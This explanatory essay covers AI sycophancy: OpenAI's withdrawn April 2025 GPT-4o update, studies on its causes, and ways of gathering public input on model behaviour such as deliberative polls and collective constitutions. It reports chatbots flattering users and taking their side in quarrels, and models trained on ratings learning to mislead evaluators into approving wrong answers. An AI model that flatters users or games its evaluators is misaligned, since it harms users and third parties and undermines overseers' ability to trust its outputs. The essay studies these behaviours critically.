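Even honest ratings can mislead a developer if people like answers that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

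### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

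An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, then:

candid answer = 1 − 0.8w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one until w, the weight on user approval, reaches about 36%. Two changes that each give approval a weight of 20% do no visible harm separately, but together they raise the weight to 40%, and training then favours flattery.

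OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no results for the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

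OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

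The New York Times later reported that return visits, as well as ratings, favoured the update. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to report that the rate at which people came back to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. Engineers made many versions of the update, and the company tested a handful on users. According to four employees, people preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

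The two accounts differ on what staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

### Removal, return and retirement

The rollback solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version the company had just restored. The March version remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions.

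OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In October, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

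OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. He had used ChatGPT since 2024, so his parents' case isn't only about the April update. A court would have to test the allegations in these suits.

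### Which signals moved the company

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or government gets worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. Exit is typical of markets and voice of politics. A customer who leaves costs the firm money but doesn't explain why they left. A customer who complains can explain the problem, but the firm can ignore them more easily if they are unlikely to leave.

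A thumbs-down is a very small act of voice, since it takes one tap and users usually don't give a reason. A return visit is the opposite of exit. The table shows which signals seem to have mattered at each step, though only OpenAI knows how it weighed them.

| Decision | Signals in favour | Signals against | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2025 | Ratings and, by the Times's account, return visits | Doubts of some expert testers | Before the public saw the model |
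| Rollback, April 2025 | Public complaints, internal data | Earlier test results | Four days after the rollout began |
| Return, August 2025 | Complaints from paying subscribers | Concern about sycophancy | Days after the removal |
| Retirement, February 2026 | Low daily use | Complaints from remaining users | About six months after the return |

User ratings came in first and supported the wrong decision. Quick feedback is useful only if people give it after they have felt the effects. A shopper who buys another loaf has already eaten the last one, but a user who asks how to handle an argument with her sister usually rates the advice before she has tried it.

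Users' complaints got the update reversed within days, probably in part because they were public. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes users filling social media with examples. She admits that ChatGPT's praise of her own work felt good until she wondered whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate. Unlike a user giving a private thumbs-up, people who read a stranger's screenshot aren't being flattered themselves, and they can see that ChatGPT praises everyone, which makes the praise worth less.

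The subscribers' complaints in August carried an implied threat to cancel. OpenAI has not said how many people cancelled, so it's hard to separate the effect of the complaints from that of lost revenue. By February the threat was weaker because only 0.1% of users were still using GPT-4o. But that figure understates demand, since people had to pay for access and then choose the model over the default. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1% could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

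Staff judgment had the least influence in April, although it was the only signal before the launch that pointed to the fault. OpenAI later promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the test results look good. The promise will be hardest to keep when a rival's chatbot is gaining users.

### When the product changes its judge

An AI system can win a user's approval by finding answers she already likes or by changing what she likes. In an invented example, a new user gives a thumbs-up to 70% of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones. A week of candid answers leaves these rates unchanged, but after a week of flattery she approves of 85% of flattering answers and only 55% of candid ones.

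| Answers she gets | Approval in week 1 | Approval in week 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid in both weeks | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Candid, then flattering | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Flattering, then candid | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| Flattering in both weeks | 60 | 85 | 145 |

A developer who looks only at the first week will choose candour, but one who looks at both weeks will choose flattery, because it makes the user easier to please in the second. The remedy in OpenAI's first statement was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps if users discover that the advice was bad, but it can make matters worse if the chatbot has changed what satisfies them.

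Asking users which style they prefer won't settle the matter either, because users come to prefer the style they have been given. After two weeks, a user who received candid answers prefers candour by 70 to 60, and a user who received flattery prefers flattery by 85 to 55.

Training on ratings of single answers doesn't reward a system for changing a user's taste over several weeks. But a company that tests several versions and keeps the one people return to most could select for this effect without intending to. No published evidence shows that this happened with GPT-4o. Galbraith made a similar charge against advertisers, though an advertisement can't adapt to each person's replies as a chatbot can.

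### Where sycophancy comes from

Raters seem to have some preference for answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They estimated how features such as truthfulness or agreement with the user's views affected raters' choices, much as Chatbot Arena does for length. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. Raters also favored truthful answers, so training on the data would encourage both truthfulness and agreement.

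Raters prefer answers that agree with them, but their labels may not cause most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, repeated the user's opinions, or affirmed the user in social situations. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, when the models had only learned from text and imitated example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it.

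A later training stage sometimes had a larger effect. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during its final round of training, which used tasks with checkable answers and no approval ratings.

These results weaken the common claim that human feedback is the main cause, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-4o. The models were much smaller, and one of the three, Tülu 3, learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4o instead of people. Thumbs ratings from users who have just received praise may also differ from the labels in a curated dataset. And developers often take example answers from other chatbots, so human approval may have shaped the imitation stage indirectly. OpenAI says that ratings probably amplified a tendency the model already had, which fits a modest version of the finding.

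### Do ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

A model can win undeserved approval through flattery or through plausible but false arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely rose. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the training.

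Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the result may come from bugs in the experiment. The training program cut stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500, so the system often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model did not receive the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the tasks, the system became more accurate as its reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

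The original experiment's first author replied that real evaluators can't check long documents either, and that many developers cut texts short. This supports the realism of a hurried judge more than it justifies asking a system about a story it has mostly not seen. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the system nor its judge has enough information to find the truth, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training on human ratings usually makes models misleading.

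### The person on the other side of the argument

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the answer also affects the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't get to rate it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

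The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts and read an answer that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either supportive or critical. The table shows the difference the supportive answers made, in points on a seven-point scale.

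| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to apologise or put things right. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would make its users less likely to apologise, even if everyone rated honestly. The supportive answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

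When people were told that the advice came from an AI system, they trusted it less than advice they believed a human had written, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone. They compared supportive advisers with critical ones but included no neutral adviser, so they can't show how far either kind moved people from where they started. For the real conflicts, the researchers heard only the participant's side and couldn't check who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects there were larger.

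The sister or colleague in the story is a third party, like hens and future generations. She is easier to protect than they are, because she exists and could speak for herself if anyone asked. A developer could have some raters judge an answer from her position, or reward answers that consider how she might see the quarrel, though neither method would reveal what happened between her and the user.

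### A newer model and its users

More recent evidence suggests that users dislike candour more than they like extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. The table leaves out the milder sycophantic version.

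| Version | Agreed with the user's stated views | Accurate after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then discussed political questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions detectably higher than the ordinary one. If that holds more widely, a company would gain little approval by making its chatbot more flattering than it already is, but would lose some by making it more candid.

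The accurate version did not detectably improve people's emails or change their opinions more often, though it was more likely to leave them less confident. With only about 50 people per version in each study, modest differences could easily have gone unnoticed. The instructions also changed the model's manner, not just its accuracy. Naveed and Fain did not test a chatbot that disagreed just as often but more warmly, which might have scored better.

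### Political campaigns try to change their judges too

A candidate who wants votes can adopt policies that people like or persuade them to like the policies she has. Campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, but it is harder than that spending would lead one to expect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined the results of 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of advertising, phone calls and visits on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Some early contact changed minds when they measured its effect immediately, but the effect faded before election day.

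Recent trials of AI persuasion found larger effects. For a 2025 *Nature* article, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make their claims less accurate. One of those methods used a reward model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most, so the training target was changing the judge's mind.

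The two sets of results measure different things. People in the AI trials had agreed to a conversation, and researchers usually asked about their views a few minutes later. Voters in a real campaign can throw away a leaflet, and they also hear from the other side. Kalla and Broockman's result therefore gives good reason to doubt that a 4-point change in an experiment would become a 4-point change in an election.

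It offers less reassurance about chatbots in daily use, because people open them willingly, come back often and usually don't hear from an opponent. But nobody normally trains a consumer chatbot to win votes. The danger with GPT-4o was that it would agree with whatever the user already believed, which tends to strengthen existing opinions rather than move everyone the same way.

### Complaints and attachment as evidence

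Users caught a mistake that OpenAI's tests had missed, and their complaints led to a rollback four days after the release began, far faster than voters could remove a government. That speed is an advantage of a product that a company can change for everyone overnight. But people complained about flattery that was obvious enough to be funny, such as ChatGPT's claim that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The less conspicuous March version, which Altman also thought too sycophantic, stayed in use for months. If a chatbot subtly takes its users' side in every quarrel, they may never see a response striking enough to share.

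Calling GPT-4o sycophantic understates the case of the people who wanted it back. Many had used it for months and could compare it with its replacement, so they knew more about it than someone who taps a thumbs-up after one answer. Some found it better for creative work. Others valued its warmth, and feeling understood can be a benefit in itself, especially for someone with few people to talk to. OpenAI has since let users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be, which serves different tastes better than one setting for everyone.

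Some evidence also links heavy use to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may use it more. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

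Wanting the model back doesn't prove that it did people good, since people in the Facebook trial felt better without the site and still valued it highly afterwards. A similar trial with GPT-4o's most attached users could have compared their mood, friendships and work with and without it. Even a clearly good result for these users wouldn't show how the model affected the people they had asked it about.

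## Choices after deliberation: Texas electricity customers and public input to AI models

A user who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up usually spent a second or two on it and heard nobody argue the other side. By contrast, the organisers of a *deliberative poll* question a random sample of people, give them balanced information and a weekend to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. James Fishkin, a political scientist then at the University of Texas, developed the method, and eight electric utilities serving Texas used it between 1996 and 1998. Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked samples of the public how AI models should behave, though with far less discussion.

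### A weekend on electricity

Texas regulators required utilities to consult their customers when planning how to meet future demand. Focus groups were too small to represent everyone, and public meetings mainly attracted people with a lot at stake. Each utility instead interviewed roughly 800 to 1,500 randomly chosen customers by telephone and invited them to an event lasting up to three days (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, 1999). About 200 people came to each event, and each received $150 to $200, plus food and a hotel room.

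A committee that included consumer groups, environmentalists and the oil industry prepared a briefing document that all its members accepted as fair. Participants talked in groups of 12 to 20 with a trained moderator, and put their questions to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. At the end they filled in the original questionnaire again.

Participants learned a good deal. In Corpus Christi, the share who knew which energy source produced the most electricity rose from 20% to 68%. But in Houston, the share who could name the customer group that used the most power fell from 70% to 58%.

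Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) report in *Listening to Customers* that most participants began by wanting their utility to pursue renewable energy first. After the discussions, more people in every poll put energy efficiency first, and in many polls fewer chose renewables. Participants had learned that wind and solar power were still expensive and could not meet all the demand. In the first three polls, they also became more favourable to building fossil-fuel plants.

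Yet customers became more willing to pay for renewables. Across the eight polls, the share who would pay extra each month rose from 52% to 84%. Depending on the utility, the median amount was $1 to $5 before the events and $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. For efficiency, the median was zero at all but one utility before the events and $1 to $3 afterwards. Luskin and colleagues suspect that many people learned how much a couple of dollars from every customer could achieve.

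### What Texans said and what they bought

In 1999 the Texas legislature required companies selling electricity for profit to get about 3% of it from renewable sources by 2009. The table lists this law alongside the survey answers and what customers later bought.

| Evidence | Who decided, and what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey before the events | Customers, on whether they would pay extra for renewables | 52% would |
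| Survey after the events | The same customers, on the same question | 84% would |
| Law of 1999 | Legislators, for all customers of for-profit sellers | About 3% renewable by 2009 |
| Purchases by 2005 | Individual customers, on whether to pay extra themselves | 1–2% did in the better competitive markets |

The last row comes from *Green Power Marketing in the United States* (Bird and Swezey, 2006), which lists 62,331 Texas households buying green power in 2004. The 2000 census counted about 7.4 million households in the state, so fewer than one in a hundred were buying it.

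How much the polls contributed to the law is uncertain. *What Texans want from their electric utility* attributes nearly $200 million of early renewable projects, "more than any other factor", to utilities' recognition of what customers wanted. Lehr and colleagues are more cautious, although three of the four had helped organise the polls. They call it "disingenuous" to credit the polls alone, and note that bids for new renewable projects were already competitive with fossil-fuel plants. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* adds that ranchers and oil producers realised they could make money from wind.

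The polls influenced Pat Wood, who chaired the state's utility commission. The Texas Tribune (2013) describes them as the unexpected source of his interest in wind. Wood said that he had not been "Mr. Tree Hugger", but that the surveys had convinced him there was a sizeable consumer market for renewable energy. Judging by the purchases, he overestimated that market.

People probably overstated what they would pay, as Lehr and colleagues warn they usually do in surveys. Some customers also had no green option, and others would have had to switch supplier. But much of the difference arises because one household's payment changes very little, as with the vote-buy gap for eggs. Austin's city utility, which was not among the eight, charged 0.4 cents extra per kilowatt-hour for renewable power, according to NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory. That is $4 a month for a household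 using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If one customer in a hundred signs up, the scheme raises $4 a month from every hundred customers, whereas charging all of them 25 cents would raise $25.

Participants made this argument in the small groups. Among those with household incomes under $25,000, the share who wanted only volunteers to pay for renewables fell from 36% to 28%. The low sign-up rate is therefore weak evidence that customers opposed the law, and stronger evidence that the $6.50 should not be taken literally.

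### Was it considered judgment?

Only about 8% of the people the pollsters tried to reach ended up attending, and they may not have been typical. Luskin and colleagues compared them with people who answered the telephone survey but did not attend. The two groups differed significantly on 16% of all the questions but on only 6% of the policy questions, close to the 5% expected by chance. Those who attended knew somewhat more and were less satisfied with their utility. The comparison suggests that people who accepted the invitation had similar policy views to those who didn't, but it leaves out the majority who never completed the telephone interview.

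The organisers could also have steered the result through their choice of speakers or briefing materials. A few persuasive experts are an unlikely explanation, because the results should then have varied from city to city. Opinions moved in broadly similar ways, even though 141 of the 231 experts spoke at only one event. A slant common to all eight events is still possible, though the oil industry and environmentalists would both have had to miss it.

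There is less evidence that the changes lasted. More than a year after the Corpus Christi event, the utility asked participants about a plan to charge every customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm. The participants found it acceptable and suggested that the utility might do more. But the utility was defending its own plan, and it asked about one cheap project instead of repeating the original questions.

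A later national poll, America in One Room, was a better test because it had a control group. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend. A year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they had voted. This shows that deliberation can have lasting effects, though participants may not have kept every opinion they held at the end of the weekend.

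Discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. The Boulder groups moved further left and the Colorado Springs groups further right. Defenders of deliberative polls reply that the polls use mixed groups, moderators and experts from opposing sides. In America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy.

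In Texas, people who had offered to pay a lot for renewables tended to lower their offers, and those who had offered little tended to raise theirs. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to learning. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low answer once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. That effect can't explain the rise from 52% to 84%, because it would not move the whole group in one direction.

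These checks support the claim that deliberation brought people closer to a considered judgment, at least on whether to pay something for renewables. But a weekend is a short time to reflect, and the dollar amounts are much less certain.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in technology, let members of the public write the principles for a language model. Anthropic used these principles, together called a constitution, to train the model with its earlier Constitutional AI method. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

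The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because early trials without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people whom AI would later affect.

Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements to start. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one (or on all of them, if there were fewer). Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

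Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The organisers then multiplied together the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution. This put the cutoff score at about 0.72. An invented example using the real sizes of the two groups shows how this differs from counting votes.

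| | Group A (708 people) | Group B (386 people) | Overall agreement | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favors written constitutions because the public can read and debate them more easily than the choices of thousands of crowdworkers. But it warns that the collective version is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than a majority vote, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of each group rejected a statement and everyone else accepted it, the statement would score 0.81 and pass, even if the people who rejected it were those it affected most.

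About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the standard one. The public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. In the paper's text, the standard model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, but a table in the paper labels the score "harmfulness".

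When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. On political questions, the public model refused to take sides more often than the standard model, which is probably why its answers matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by two or three percentage points. Members of the public had asked for an impartial assistant, and their principles made the model less likely to repeat their opinions.

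Nobody knows how much each principle influenced the model. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this.

The exercise was also closer to a vote than to a deliberative poll, since participants read one another's statements but didn't discuss them or hear from experts. Participants agreed on most of the statements, but it is easy to agree that an AI model should be respectful when the statement doesn't mention any tradeoffs.

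### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and reports that the changes included new guidelines on political content.

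As in any survey, the agreement figure depends heavily on which questions OpenAI asked. OpenAI also decided what to do about the disagreements. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, it turned them into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some selection is reasonable, because respondents can favour something unsafe or technically impossible. But a company could also adopt the changes that are easy for it to make and postpone the rest.

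Texas utilities could have done the same, except that state regulators had to approve their plans and had often attended the events. No regulator had ordered OpenAI's survey. The company released the data, so outsiders can at least compare the public's answers with the changes it made. It could go further by promising in advance to give a reason for each proposal it rejects, much as Welsh public bodies must respond to the commissioner for future generations.

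OpenAI has since written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in ways for the public to give feedback, including collective alignment.

### The Habermas Machine

AI models can also help people deliberate. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on small groups in Britain that discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports the results.

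Each participant gave the system their opinion. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, participants criticised it, and the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas people who only read one another's opinions stayed as divided as before.

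The system was trained with a reward model to write the statements that would win the most approval from the group. It therefore has the same weakness as a chatbot trained on ratings, because a vague statement might win approval by avoiding the disagreement. The revised statements prominently included dissenting views, which is some evidence against this. But a group can converge on a well-written draft without learning anything new about immigration. To find out, researchers could test participants' knowledge before and after, as the Texas pollsters did, and ask them again some months later.

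*Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. A person can read a fair summary of her neighbour's view without having to explain her own to him. The lack of that exchange probably matters more for a divided town than for a company that wants to know which rules people can accept.

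### Principles and particular answers

Deliberation costs much more per person than ordinary rating. The Texas utilities paid each participant $150 to $200 to attend, not counting the cost of hotels, moderators and telephone interviews. Kirk and colleagues paid their raters about £10.50 each. Longer processes cost far more. British Columbia's 2004 citizens' assembly on electoral reform, which met over most of a year, had a budget of C$5.5 million for 160 members, or about C$34,000 each.

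These costs rule out deliberating about every answer a model might give. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. If a Texas-style event with 200 people could rank the answers to ten prompts in a weekend, covering all 33,000 would take 3,300 weekends and about $100 million in attendance payments at the lower rate. Participants could instead spend a single weekend producing a short list of principles, which an AI model could apply to millions of answers.

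Somebody still has to decide what the principles mean in a given case. The public constitution favours both honest answers and friendly ones, but these conflict when a user asks whether her dull first novel is ready to send to publishers. Huang and colleagues selected each principle separately and left the model to resolve such conflicts, and they acknowledge that this part needs much more human input.

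A panel could deliberate about some of these conflicts and then check how the model resolves others. If it reviewed 100 of the model's decisions, chosen at random, and agreed with 90, its rate of agreement across all the model's decisions would probably be within about six percentage points of 90%. The panel would see only a tiny share of the answers, but it would judge how the model applied the principles as well as the principles themselves.
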